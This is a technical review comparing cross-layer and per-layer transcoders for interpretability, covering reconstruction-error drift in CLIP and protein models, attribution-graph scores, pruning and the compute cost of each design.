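CLTs improved the uncorrected predictions in the language model but showed no such advantage in an experiment with images. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained both designs on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with written descriptions. Its image part is a 12-layer transformer that turns each square patch of a picture into a token and adds a class token, whose final vector represents the whole picture. To classify a picture, the program picks the class whose name has the vector closest to this one.

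Both designs had 128 active features per token at each layer. Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced the MLPs in a block of consecutive layers that always included the last one, and let the errors of each replaced layer carry forward into the next. The table gives the percentage of images the model classified correctly in each of three datasets when they replaced the MLP outputs for all tokens. The first figure in each pair is for PLTs and the second is for the CLT.

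| Layers replaced | CIFAR-100 | COCO | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.65 | 43.12 | 80.42 |
| Last 2 | 61.48 / 61.20 | 43.00 / 43.10 | 80.74 / 80.58 |
| Last 5 | 61.10 / 62.08 | 42.96 / 43.10 | 80.02 / 80.44 |
| Last 9 | 56.16 / 54.84 | 41.14 / 41.34 | 76.54 / 75.36 |
| All 12 | 53.89 / 51.12 | 39.54 / 39.12 | 70.10 / 68.90 |

Both designs lost considerable accuracy when all 12 layers were replaced. On every collection, the CLT did slightly worse than the other design in this test but slightly better when only the last five layers were replaced. This pattern is at least consistent with the recursion. When the first seven layers are intact, all the CLT features that read there receive a stream free of transcoder errors, so they pass none on to the last five layers. When every layer is replaced, only first-layer features have this benefit, and a feature that responds wrongly at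 an early layer writes its mistake to many later ones. Most of the gaps are small, however, and another training run might reverse some of them.

Replacing the early layers did more damage per layer than replacing the later ones. On ImageNet-100, replacing the last nine layers with the CLT lowered the score by about 5 points (0.6 per layer), and also replacing the first three lowered it by another 6.5 (2.2 per layer). The per-layer loss was also larger for the early layers on the other two datasets. Yet the CLT reconstructs the very first layers almost perfectly, at least on CIFAR-100, where Chatzoudis and colleagues plotted the error by depth. Its largest errors are at about the eighth to tenth layers. Early errors seem to do more damage because they pass through more of the network.

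When Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced the MLP outputs at all 12 layers for the class token alone, accuracy stayed within half a point of the original for both designs. When they replaced the outputs for the patches alone, the CLT's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 51.12 percent, the same as with all tokens replaced. The final classification uses only the class token, so the patches' errors must have reached that token through attention.

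The class token may be so robust simply because the patches still had their original MLPs, so it could keep drawing on accurate information from them. The paper's explanation is that the CLT builds its MLP outputs from features at many layers, which makes an error at any one layer matter less. But that doesn't explain why accuracy held up just as well with PLTs, which rebuild each output from a single layer.

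The error on clean inputs can be a poor measure of drift. On a version of CLIP with smaller patches, Chatzoudis and colleagues trained one CLT with JumpReLU and another that keeps the 128 strongest features at each layer. On clean inputs from CIFAR-100, both left about 6.3 percent of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained. When all layers and tokens were replaced, the JumpReLU CLT lowered accuracy from 65.97 to 62.45 percent, and the other lowered it to 58.82 percent, about twice the drop.

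Accuracy is an indirect measure of agreement between the two models. Replacing the last five layers with the CLT raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 61.65 to 62.08 percent, so the altered model did slightly better than the original instead of matching it. Two models can also have the same accuracy but make different mistakes.

### Protein models

The largest reported advantage for CLTs comes from *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders* (2026). Tsui, Talreja and colleagues worked with a small version of ESM2, a language model that treats a protein as text whose tokens are amino acids. This version has six layers and 8 million parameters. They trained a CLT and a set of PLTs, each with 3,200 features per layer, of which 16 were active per token (96 across all layers). They call the resulting method ProtoMech.

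ESM2 doesn't classify proteins by itself, so Tsui and colleagues trained small models, called probes, on the output of the original model's last MLP. One set of probes predicted whether a protein belonged to a given family, and another predicted how well mutated versions of a protein would function. The researchers then ran the probes on the CLT's and the PLTs' reconstructions of that output. They scored the family predictions by F1, which combines the share of family members that the probe finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. They scored the function predictions by their rank correlation with laboratory measurements, across 12 sets of experiments.

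On families, the original model scored 0.92, the CLT 0.82 and the PLTs 0.50. On function, the CLT and the PLTs scored nearly the same, at 0.41 and 0.38, compared with 0.50 for the original.

Tsui and colleagues obtained these figures by adding the original model's attention output at every layer of the replacement model, so errors could travel from one MLP to the next through the residual stream but could not affect attention. They also tried a "full" version, in which attention worked on the altered stream, as in Ameisen and colleagues' uncorrected test, and performance fell sharply. In a third, "direct" version, which exists only for the CLT, every encoder read the original model's stream, and the features' contributions to the last MLP output were added up. Errors could not build up in this version, and it performed best. Accumulated error therefore makes a clear difference even in a CLT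 with only six layers.

The choice of version also affects comparisons between CLTs and PLTs. Tsui and colleagues strengthened selected features to design new variants of seven proteins, and used a separate model to estimate how well the variants would work. On four summary measures per protein, the CLT beat the PLTs in 71 percent of cases when it used the direct version and in 61 percent when it used the same version as the PLTs.

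Members of the same group repeated the comparison on ProGen3, a model that generates protein sequences one amino acid at a time (Tsui, Deinzer and colleagues, 2026, *Circuit Tracing in Autoregressive Protein Language Models*). The version they used has ten layers and 112 million parameters. Instead of an ordinary MLP, each layer has several smaller networks and sends each token to some of them. The transcoders imitated the combined output of these networks.

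In the main test, the model received the first 80 percent of a real protein and had to generate the rest. Tsui and colleagues then measured how probable the new part was under the original ProGen3, using the average negative log-likelihood per amino acid (lower is better). They also tested how well the models filled gaps within a protein and how well their probabilities predicted the effects of mutations. The table shows these results alongside those for ESM2.

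| Model and task | Measure | Original | CLT | PLTs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM2, protein families | F1 score | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| ESM2, function | Rank correlation | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| ProGen3, continuing a protein | Negative log-likelihood | 2.00 | 2.50 | 2.57 |
| ProGen3, filling a gap | Negative log-likelihood | 2.91 | 2.89 | 2.87 |
| ProGen3, effects of mutations | Rank correlation | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

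The CLT followed the original slightly more closely than the PLTs did when continuing a protein. Replacement with PLTs raised the negative log-likelihood by 0.57, and with the CLT the increase was 0.07 smaller, a reduction of about an eighth. Per amino acid, the original assigned the CLT's continuations about 61 percent of the probability it assigned to its own, and the PLTs' continuations about 57 percent. In filling gaps, the original and both replacements performed almost equally. Tsui and colleagues attribute this to the original model's poor performance on the task, which left little for a replacement to lose.

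This replacement model received even more information from the original than the one for ESM2 did. Besides the true attention outputs, it received the original model's activations from the previous step each time it added an amino acid, so its errors could not accumulate along the sequence. The likelihood also measures only plausibility, so a replacement could generate a completely different protein from the original's and still score well, as long as the original model assigned that protein a high probability.

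### Why the advantage varies so much

The five tests differ in how much of the computation the researchers left to the transcoders and in what they compared at the end.

| Test | Supplied by the original model | What researchers compared | CLT relative to PLTs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, uncorrected | Nothing beyond its own attention layers | Most likely next token | Better |
| Language model, disturbed | Stored errors, attention patterns, normalisation factors | Changes in activations | Similar direction, larger error at first, slightly slower growth |
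| CLIP, all layers and tokens | Nothing beyond its own attention layers | Accuracy of classification | Slightly worse |
| ESM2 | True attention outputs | Probes on the last MLP output | Much better on one task, slightly better on the other |
| ProGen3 | True attention outputs and activations from earlier steps | Likelihoods and rank correlation | Slightly better or equal |

Only the tests on the uncorrected language model and CLIP include the whole build-up of error. Nearly all the damage in CLIP came through attention, which suggests that the protein tests leave out much of the error. ProtoMech's CLT still did better than the PLTs in the full version, where attention was also affected, so its advantage doesn't depend on attention being unaffected. But the protein scores in the table overstate how closely both designs would follow the original without that help.

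The large gap on protein families probably comes more from the measurement than from drift, since the same transcoders, run in the same way, produced a gap of only 0.03 on function. One likely reason is that families are scored by F1 and function by rank correlation. A family probe compares a number with a fixed threshold, so a systematic reconstruction error can push nearly all proteins to the same side and ruin the F1 score. Rank correlation doesn't change when an error shifts every prediction by the same amount. The PLTs' family scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.34 against 0.19 for the CLT, as one would expect if some probes failed completely and others still worked.

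The probes also favoured the CLT because they were applied only to the output of the last MLP. The PLTs reconstructed this output from 16 active features per token, while the CLT could use up to 96, because features from all six layers write to the last one. The CLT would probably have reconstructed the output better even if no error had built up across the layers. In most other tests, the prediction depends on the whole residual stream, and the last MLP contributes only part of it.

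The number of active features per layer may also matter. An L0 of 88 across the 18-layer language model averages about 5 active features per MLP, compared with 16 per layer in ESM2 and 128 in CLIP. A CLT gains by sharing one feature among several layers, and the gain should be greatest when each layer has few features of its own. The results fit this, with a clear advantage in the language model and none in CLIP, but so much else varied among the three experiments that they can't isolate the effect of the number of features.

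CLIP may also have fewer features that a CLT can share across layers. Chatzoudis and colleagues found that, for patches, most of each reconstructed MLP output came from features at the same layer, with modest contributions from neighbouring layers. A CLT that works this way is close to a set of PLTs, so the two should drift by similar amounts. The class token drew on features from many layers, but replacing its MLP outputs alone did so little harm that neither design had much to improve. It is unclear whether the same-layer pattern in patches reflects how CLIP processes them or how the researchers trained the CLT. They allowed 128 active features at every layer regardless of how many layers each feature wrote to, so training did little to encourage the CLT to merge similar features from different layers into one.

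## How much shorter are the traced paths, and how much less do errors interrupt them?

Tracing stops at every error node in an attribution graph. A CLT could reduce the influence lost at these nodes by sending less of the signal through them at each step, or by using fewer steps between the prompt and the answer. Ameisen and colleagues scored graphs from both designs, and their example figures suggest that most of the gain comes from using fewer steps.

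### From a graph to a score

The weight of an edge is how much its source directly contributes to the target's input on a given prompt, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The weights of all the edges into a feature add up to its input before the activation function. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so comparing two graphs requires summarizing them.

Let $g_{ts}$ be the weight of the edge from source $s$ to target $t$. Ameisen and colleagues drop the sign of each weight and divide it by the total for all the edges into the same target:

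$$A_{ts} = \frac{|g_{ts}|}{\sum_u |g_{tu}|}.$$

Each node's inputs now sum to 1, and $A_{ts}$ is the share of $t$'s input that comes from $s$. The paper also mentions setting negative weights to zero instead of dropping their signs. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. If half of the output's input comes from a feature, and 80 percent of that feature's input comes from a token, the path from the token through the feature to the output has a strength of 0.4.

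Powers of the matrix $A$ add up these strengths. An entry of $A^2$ is the total strength of all paths with two edges between a pair of nodes, an entry of $A^3$ covers the paths with three edges, and so on. The sum over all lengths is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Edges only lead from earlier layers to later ones, so no path can loop and the series ends after a finite number of terms. The entry $B_{ts}$ is the influence of $s$ on $t$. When a graph has several output nodes, researchers average their influence values, giving more weight to more probable outputs. The open-source library that Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe includes the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if these already hold 95 percent of the probability.

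The same numbers define a random walk backwards through the graph. The walk starts at the output and, at each step, follows one of the current node's incoming edges back to its source. The probability of following an edge is equal to that edge's share. The walk ends when it reaches a token or an error node, since neither has incoming edges. A node's influence on the output is the probability that the walk passes through it.

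All three measures follow from this walk:

- The replacement score is the probability that the walk ends at a token and not at an error node.
- The average path length is the average number of steps in the walks that end at a token.
- The completeness score is the share of all steps, over many walks, that do not land on an error node.

Zhuo and colleagues write the completeness score in an equivalent form. For each feature and for the output, they calculate the share of its input that comes from tokens and features. They then average these shares, weighting each feature by its influence on the output and the output itself by 1.

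The two scores are linked by a simple identity. A walk can land on an error node only once, because it ends there, and the probability that it does so is $1-R$, where $R$ is the replacement score. If the average walk has $N$ steps, the share of steps that land on error nodes is $(1-R)/N$. That share is also $1-C$, where $C$ is the completeness score, so

$$1-R = N\,(1-C).$$

The influence lost to error nodes is therefore the average number of steps, $N$, times the loss per step. $N$ differs somewhat from the average path length because it includes walks that end at error nodes.

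### A graph with five nodes

Suppose a graph has one token, one error node, an early feature F, a later feature G and one output. The edges have the following weights.

| Target | Weights of incoming edges | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| F | Token +9, error −1 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| G | F +8, error +2 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| Output | G +5, F −3, error +2 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |

The next table gives the output's row in each power of $A$. For example, a two-edge path to the output can start at F and pass through G (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4), or start at the token and pass through F (0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27).

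| Number of edges | G | F | Token | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Influence on the output | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.37 |

The replacement score is the token's influence, 0.63, of which 0.27 comes from the two-edge path and 0.36 from the three-edge path. The average path length is therefore (2 × 0.27 + 3 × 0.36) / 0.63, or about 2.6.

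The completeness score is a weighted average of the shares of non-error input, which are 0.8 for the output, 0.8 for G and 0.9 for F. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.7, the score is 1.83 / 2.2, or about 0.83. The weights add up to the average number of steps, 2.2, because a walk takes one step from each node it visits that has inputs. The identity holds, since 2.2 steps with a loss of 0.168 per step give a total loss of 0.37.

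### The comparison at 10 million features

Ameisen and colleagues trained a CLT and a set of PLTs for their 18-layer research model, each with a total of 10 million features across all layers. They published graphs from both for the same prompts and labelled some graphs with their path lengths or scores.

| Prompt | Measure | CLT | PLTs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Zagreb:Croatia :: Copenhagen:" | Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |
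| "Examiner interviews are available via" | Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| "Examiner interviews are available via" | Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |

Each figure describes a single graph, and the path lengths come from a different prompt than the scores. Both prompts belong to a set that the researchers put together while developing the method. For their systematic evaluation, they used 260 filtered passages from the Pile and published the averages only as plots. These averages support the same ranking. The CLT's graphs had shorter paths, and switching from PLTs to CLTs improved the two scores more than any other change in method. Adding features also helped a lot, though with diminishing returns.

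The example figures have since circulated as general results. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents all six as a comparison of the two designs without mentioning that they come from individual prompts. The average improvement could be larger or smaller than in these examples.

A path with $n$ edges passes through $n-1$ features, so the average path on the Copenhagen prompt passes through 1.3 features in the CLT's graph and 2.7 in the PLTs'. The CLT therefore roughly halves the number of features to interpret along a path. Both averages are small for a model with 17 MLPs because an edge can cross many layers and because the averages include paths that go straight from a token to the output through attention alone.

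### Why one score moves and the other does not

The completeness scores differ by only 0.02, so error nodes supply nearly the same share of the input to an important node in both graphs, 20 percent with the CLT and 22 percent with the PLTs. The replacement scores differ by 0.24. Shi and colleagues suggest that this gap is larger because shorter paths have fewer opportunities to reach an error node.

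A rough calculation supports this. If each step keeps a share $c$ of the influence, a path of $n$ steps keeps about $c^n$. Taking $c$ from one prompt and $n$ from the other gives $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$ for the CLT and $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$ for the PLTs, close to the actual replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. Combining the PLTs' completeness with the CLT's shorter paths would give 0.56, while combining the CLT's completeness with the PLTs' longer paths would give 0.44.

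Because this illustration combines two prompts, the close match may be partly luck. To avoid mixing prompts, we can use the identity to calculate the number of steps on the second prompt from that prompt's own scores. For the CLT, $N$ is 0.39 / 0.20, or about 2.0 steps, and for the PLTs it is 0.63 / 0.22, or about 2.9. If the PLTs had still lost 22 percent per step but needed only 2.0 steps, their replacement score would have been 0.57 instead of 0.37. Fewer steps thus account for about 0.20 of the 0.24 difference. If we change the loss per step first and then the number of steps, fewer steps account for 0.18. Either way, they account for at least three quarters of the gain on this prompt.

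The measured path lengths probably understate the difference between the designs. The averages include only paths that reach a token, and longer paths are more likely to hit an error node first and be excluded. This lowers the average for both designs, but probably more for the PLTs, because they have more long paths.

The loss of influence is also a different quantity from the reconstruction error. In the CLT's graph for the second prompt, 39 percent of the influence leads back to error nodes, while the same CLT has an average reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent. Shi and colleagues warn against treating such figures as estimates of the same unexplained fraction. Reconstruction error compares squared lengths at each layer, whereas the graph scores add up unsquared contributions, and the replacement score compounds them over several steps. Some of a feature's input also comes directly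 from the tokens, which have no reconstruction error.

Zhuo et al. and Draye et al. have since reported CLTs for other models with completeness scores of 0.90 to 0.95 and replacement scores of about 0.6 to 0.8. Even at a completeness score of 0.95, losing 5 percent per step adds up to about 20 percent if the average walk takes four steps.

### Pruning

Researchers rarely read a complete graph. Ameisen and colleagues first remove the nodes with the least influence on the output, by default keeping those that together account for about 80 percent of the influence. They then remove weak edges between the remaining nodes. The two steps typically leave about 10 percent of the nodes and 0.2 percent of the edges.

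When they score a pruned graph, they count the removed nodes as errors, because a reader can no longer trace anything through them. They give four versions of a graph for a prompt in which the model completes the acronym of the "International Advanced Security Group". As a further illustration, the last two columns below show the completeness score raised to the powers 2.3 and 3.7, the path lengths from the Copenhagen prompt.

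| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score | Traceable after 2.3 steps | Traceable after 3.7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

The shorter path preserves about 1.2 times as much influence as the longer one with the lightest pruning, and about 1.6 times as much at the default setting. The advantage of short paths therefore grows as researchers prune more to make a graph readable. These figures are approximate because pruning also changes which paths remain, and so changes their average length.

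### The Copenhagen chain

On the analogy prompt, which the model completes with "Denmark", some of the extra steps in the PLTs' graph come from the chain of Copenhagen features. The CLT reduces this chain to features at layer 1, so nobody has to work out that the features along it mean the same thing and group them by hand.

Extending the earlier invented example from three doublings to seven shows how this affects the scores. Both designs again reproduce 90 percent of every MLP output, and error nodes add back the missing 10 percent. The PLTs use seven features in a row, while the CLT uses one.

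| Measure | PLTs | CLT |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| Completeness score | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Replacement score | 0.70 | 0.90 |

As in the real graphs, the two designs differ little in completeness but a lot in replacement, even though here they are equally accurate at every layer. In the PLTs' chain, half of the signal at any point comes from the latest MLP, and a tenth of that half is error. Each layer therefore reduces the traceable share by 5 percent, leaving 70 percent after seven layers. The CLT's feature reads the signal before any error has entered it, so all of its input can be traced back to the token.

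Ameisen and colleagues also think a CLT is less exposed to what they call chain-breaking. If the PLTs have no feature for the signal at one layer, that layer's whole contribution goes into an error node, and a researcher following the chain back from the output can't trace it past that point. In the invented chain, losing any one of the seven features makes half of the final signal untraceable. The other half can still be traced because the residual stream also carries the signal past the gap. In a chain that grows by only 4.5 percent per layer, as GPT-2 XL's residual stream does, one missing feature would make about 4 percent of the final signal untraceable.

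The CLT has fewer features that could be missing, but a missing one loses more of the signal. If it lacked its only feature for the doubling signal, 99 percent of the final signal would come from error nodes. If every feature has the same small probability $q$ of being missing, the expected share of the signal lost is about $3.5q$ for the PLTs (seven chances to lose half) and about $q$ for the CLT. The CLT's advantage in this example is therefore a factor of about 3.5, even though the PLTs use seven times as many features. A trained CLT would probably also have later features that pick up part of a signal its early features miss.

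The CLT's merged chain leaves out an interaction that appears in the PLTs' graph. There, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce one another through the following layers. Since Denmark is the answer to the analogy, this interaction may be part of how the model settles on its answer, and not just a repetition of something it already had.

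Ameisen and colleagues say that if the original model also works this way, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful here. The PLTs' graph can't show whether the original model does, because it too describes a replacement, whose features may respond to one another in ways that the original MLPs do not. Finding out would require intervening on the original model, for instance by suppressing the Denmark signal at a middle layer and checking whether the Copenhagen signal weakens afterwards.

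### What the scores leave out

Dropping the signs of the weights makes opposing effects add up when they should cancel. In the five-node graph, F has more influence on the output than G, 0.7 against 0.5, but F raises the output through G and lowers it directly. The output is 5 − 3 + 2 = 4, where the 5 comes from G and the −3 comes directly from F. Without F, G would fall from 10 to 2 and contribute only 1, the −3 would disappear, and the output would be 1 + 2 = 3. Switching off F, the most influential feature, would therefore lower the output by only a quarter.

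On real graphs, influence has still proved a useful guide to a feature's importance. Ameisen and colleagues switched off features one at a time and measured how much the original model's output probabilities changed. Influence predicted the size of the change better than the weight of the feature's direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation did. The test also ignored the direction of the change, so it supports influence as a measure of how much a feature matters, but not of whether the feature helps or hinders a particular answer.

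Taking absolute values also favours graphs with many active features. Each feature has its own edge, but all of a layer's reconstruction error at one position sits in a single node, so its positive and negative parts cancel before the absolute value is taken. Suppose a node receives 2 from one feature and 2 from an error node, so half of its input counts as explained. If two features contributing 5 and −3 replaced the single feature, the node would receive the same total input, but the explained share would rise to 8 out of 10.

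Extra features can also raise the scores by leaving less error. Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that a graph using all the neurons of the original MLPs has a replacement score of 1, although it is far too dense to read. Comparisons between transcoders are therefore fair only at a similar L0. Zhuo and colleagues also attribute the second-highest replacement score in their comparison of four CLTs to extra features. The CLT with that score had the most active features and the worst reconstruction error.

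The scores treat the attention patterns as fixed, so a graph shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions Aunt Sally and ends with the word "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally", and the graph has direct edges from features for the earlier "Sally" to the output. The important step here is finding the right word to copy. In simple models, attention heads do this by looking for a token that followed an earlier "Aunt", but the graph shows nothing about this step.

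The graph for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended has the same problem. It traces the answer "B" back to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but leaves out how the model identified 1945 as correct. The researchers investigated further and found three features that seem to mark correct answers and that act through attention. Short, direct paths like the one from the "(b)" feature improve a graph's scores on all three measures, even where they bypass the part of the computation that a researcher wants to understand. Hanna and colleagues also list features relevant to attention among the things that transcoder graphs often fail to capture.

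The graph also omits inactive features by default. For example, Haiku has features for declining to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the model answers, the suppressed features are inactive and do not appear in the graph. Their absence does not lower the scores, even if the suppression was the decisive step.

All three measures describe the local replacement model and do not test whether the original model takes the same steps. Suppose both designs reproduced every MLP output perfectly in the chain of seven doublings. There would be no error nodes, so completeness and replacement would be 1 for both. The average path length would be 4.5 for the PLTs and 2.0 for the CLT, so the CLT would appear to be the better explanation. But if something changed the signal after the first layer, only the PLTs would respond as the original model does, as in the version with three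 layers.

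## Do the gains hold at equal cost, and can cheaper designs match them?

In the comparison by Ameisen and colleagues, the CLT and the PLTs each had 10 million features, but the CLT had five times as many weights. PLTs with as many weights as the CLT would have had many more features.

### The cost of a feature

The extra weights are all in the decoders. With $L$ layers and the same number of features in each, a set of PLTs has $L$ decoder matrices and a CLT has $L(L+1)/2$, which is $(L+1)/2$ times as many. Both also have $L$ encoder matrices, so the CLT's total number of weights is larger by a factor of

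$$\frac{L + L(L+1)/2}{2L} = \frac{L+3}{4}.$$

The factor grows with the depth of the model.

| Model | Layers with an MLP | Decoder weights, CLT relative to PLTs | All weights, CLT relative to PLTs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (smallest version) | 12 | 6.5 | 3.75 |
| 18-layer research model | 17 | 9 | 5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 13.5 | 7.25 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36 | 18.5 | 9.75 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 31.5 | 16.25 |

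In a straightforward implementation, compute grows with the number of weights. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B on a billion tokens takes about 210 hours on one H100 GPU. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so PLTs with the same number of features would take about 29 hours at the same efficiency.

Much of the extra computation is avoidable. Standard code multiplies every decoder vector by its feature's activation, even though nearly all the activations are zero. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model has about 90 million decoder vectors, but only 88 features are active per token, so it needs fewer than 1,500 of those vectors for each token. Ameisen and colleagues did not skip the rest, but later projects have. Zhuo and colleagues cut the time per training step from 1.03 to 0.36 seconds on 128 GPUs, partly by skipping inactive features and partly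 by dividing the work differently among the GPUs.

Once the code skips inactive features, the encoders account for most of the computation, and a CLT has no more encoder weights than PLTs with the same number of features. Comparing them at equal feature counts would then be nearly fair in compute but still unfair in memory. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google's open collection of autoencoders and transcoders for the Gemma 3 models, reports that skipping inactive features made a CLT's computation grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers. The number of weights still grew with the square of the number of layers, so the team had to spread the decoders over many devices.

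Researchers therefore have to choose what to hold equal. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026), which uses a CLT as a baseline for another method, matches the number of features per layer and, to within 5 percent, the number of active features. It does not claim to match the number of weights and reports training time instead.

### CLTs and PLTs on the same budget

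Ameisen and colleagues found that, with the same training compute, CLTs did better than PLTs on some measures and about equally well on others. Each CLT feature takes more compute to train, but a CLT makes up for this by needing far fewer features for the same performance. Where the two performed about equally, most of the CLT's lead at equal feature counts must have come from its extra training compute. The comparison did not use code that skips inactive features, which would have saved more compute for the CLTs than for the PLTs.

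*The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reported a larger replication later that year, by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations. They trained several designs for GPT-2 on 100 million tokens and scored the attribution graphs on 260 prompts. Their PLTs had 131,072 features per layer and their CLTs had 32,768, so by the formula above the PLTs had about 7 percent more weights.

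The CLTs generally had higher replacement scores at the same L0, at least up to a few hundred active features per token. The PLTs were "not dramatically worse", and the ranking was the same on Llama 3.2 1B. This check used public models but was not fully independent, since some of the researchers had also developed the original method.

Matching the number of weights may have put the PLTs at a disadvantage in training. They had four times as many features as the CLT but the same number active, so each PLT feature was active on average a quarter as often and had fewer examples to learn from. Ameisen and colleagues had trained larger transcoders for longer. However, with code that skips inactive features, the PLTs would use considerably more compute than the CLT, because their encoders are four times as large.

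The replication also suggests that L0 during training is the wrong quantity to match if researchers only read pruned graphs. When Lindsey and colleagues pruned graphs from CLTs with different L0 values to the same size, the best scores came from CLTs with roughly 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graph was meant to keep. A transcoder that does well at a low L0 without pruning therefore may not give the best small graph.

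### A linear shortcut in each layer

The simplest way to make PLTs more like a CLT is to add a skip connection, as Paulo and colleagues did in their skip transcoders. It is a matrix that maps the MLP's input directly to its output, alongside the features:

$$T(x) = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec} + W_{skip}\,x.$$

The features then only have to represent what a linear map can't. In GPT-2, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, the extra matrix adds about 0.3 percent to the weights of a PLT of the size used in the replication.

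A skip connection also lets a feature affect the outputs of later MLPs without activating another feature. Suppose a feature at layer 5 writes a vector $v$ to the residual stream. If we ignore normalisation and attention, the skip connection at layer 6 adds $W^6_{skip}v$ to that layer's output. The skip connection at layer 7 receives both vectors and adds $W^7_{skip}(v + W^6_{skip}v)$. The feature therefore has something like a decoder for every later layer, as in a CLT. However, all features share the same skip matrices, whereas each CLT feature can learn its own decoder vectors.

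On GPT-2, skip PLTs had lower reconstruction error than ordinary PLTs at the same L0, but their replacement scores were no better, and often worse, except at very low L0. On Llama 3.2 1B, skip PLTs had a net advantage over ordinary PLTs, though a smaller one than CLTs had.

Lindsey and colleagues suspect that skip connections pass on errors from earlier layers. During training, a skip connection reads the original model's residual stream, which includes everything that earlier transcoders fail to reconstruct. It can use this information to predict the MLP's output, which lowers the reconstruction error. In the attribution graph, however, the same information comes from the error nodes of earlier layers. The replacement score counts only what the skip connection carries from tokens and features.

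In an invented example, an MLP's output contributes 10 units to the input of a later feature. Four fifths of the part that passes through the transcoder's features traces back to tokens, but most of the part that passes through the skip connection traces back to earlier errors.

| Source | PLT: units | PLT: traceable | Skip PLT: units | Skip PLT: traceable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 7 | 5.6 | 6 | 4.8 |
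| Skip connection | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.8 |
| Error node of this layer | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 5.6 | 10 | 5.6 |

The layer's own error falls from 3 units to 1, but the traceable share stays at 56 percent. If 80 percent of the skip connection's contribution were traceable too, the share would rise to 72 percent. The effect on the score therefore depends on what passes through the skip connection, which may be why the results differed between GPT-2 and Llama.

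McDougall and colleagues report a more favourable result for Gemma 3 1B. Skip connections lowered the reconstruction error of both PLTs and CLTs. On a single prompt, which asks for an acronym, both designs also needed fewer features to account for a given share of the influence in the graph. Needing fewer features doesn't imply a better replacement score, because a graph can concentrate its influence in fewer features and still lose as much of it to error nodes.

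### Do cross-layer decoders only carry a linear signal?

One hypothesis for why CLTs work is that MLPs are partly linear, so when an early feature writes to the residual stream, later MLPs respond with a roughly linear transformation of what it wrote. A CLT's cross-layer decoders would then simply learn those responses. If that were the whole explanation, skip connections should provide most of the benefit with little extra compute. They do not, and Lindsey and colleagues list this as an open problem.

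The failure is evidence against the simplest form of the hypothesis, but does not refute it. A skip connection passes on errors along with features, while a cross-layer decoder passes on only its own feature's activation. Skip PLTs could therefore score poorly even if the useful signal were entirely linear. To separate the two possibilities, Ameisen and colleagues suggested learning linear maps from layer to layer, shared by all features, and applying them only to the features' outputs. If this design matched a CLT, separate decoders for every feature would be unnecessary.

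### Sharing decoders between layers

Lindsey and colleagues also tried to save weights by sharing the decoders themselves. In their incremental CLT, each layer has one encoder matrix and one decoder matrix, as with PLTs, but the decoder receives the sum of all the activations so far:

$$\hat{y}_\ell = W^{\ell}_{dec}\,(z_1 + z_2 + \cdots + z_\ell).$$

For example, feature number 40 has an encoder at every layer. The outputs of its encoders at layers 1, 2 and 3 add up to a single activation, which multiplies one decoder vector at layer 3. This takes little compute because each layer only adds its new activations to a running total. Training still needs more memory for activations than training PLTs does, because the layers can't be trained one at a time.

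The incremental CLT performed about as well as PLTs with a similar number of weights, and about as well as a full CLT when it had a skip connection. The table compares the designs on GPT-2, with the number of weights calculated from their sizes.

| Design | Features per layer | Decoder matrices | Weights relative to PLTs | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLTs | 131,072 | 12 | 1 | Baseline |
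| Skip PLTs | 131,072 | 12 | 1.00 | Similar or lower |
| Incremental CLT | 98,304 | 12 | 0.75 | Similar to PLTs |
| Incremental CLT with skip connection | 98,304 | 12 | 0.75 | Similar to the CLT |
| CLT | 32,768 | 78 | 0.94 | Generally highest |

The incremental CLT with a skip connection is the only cheaper design here that matches the full CLT. It is unclear why the skip connection helps this design but not PLTs, and Lindsey and colleagues were still investigating this when they published. The design also gives up the property that a feature reads at only one layer.

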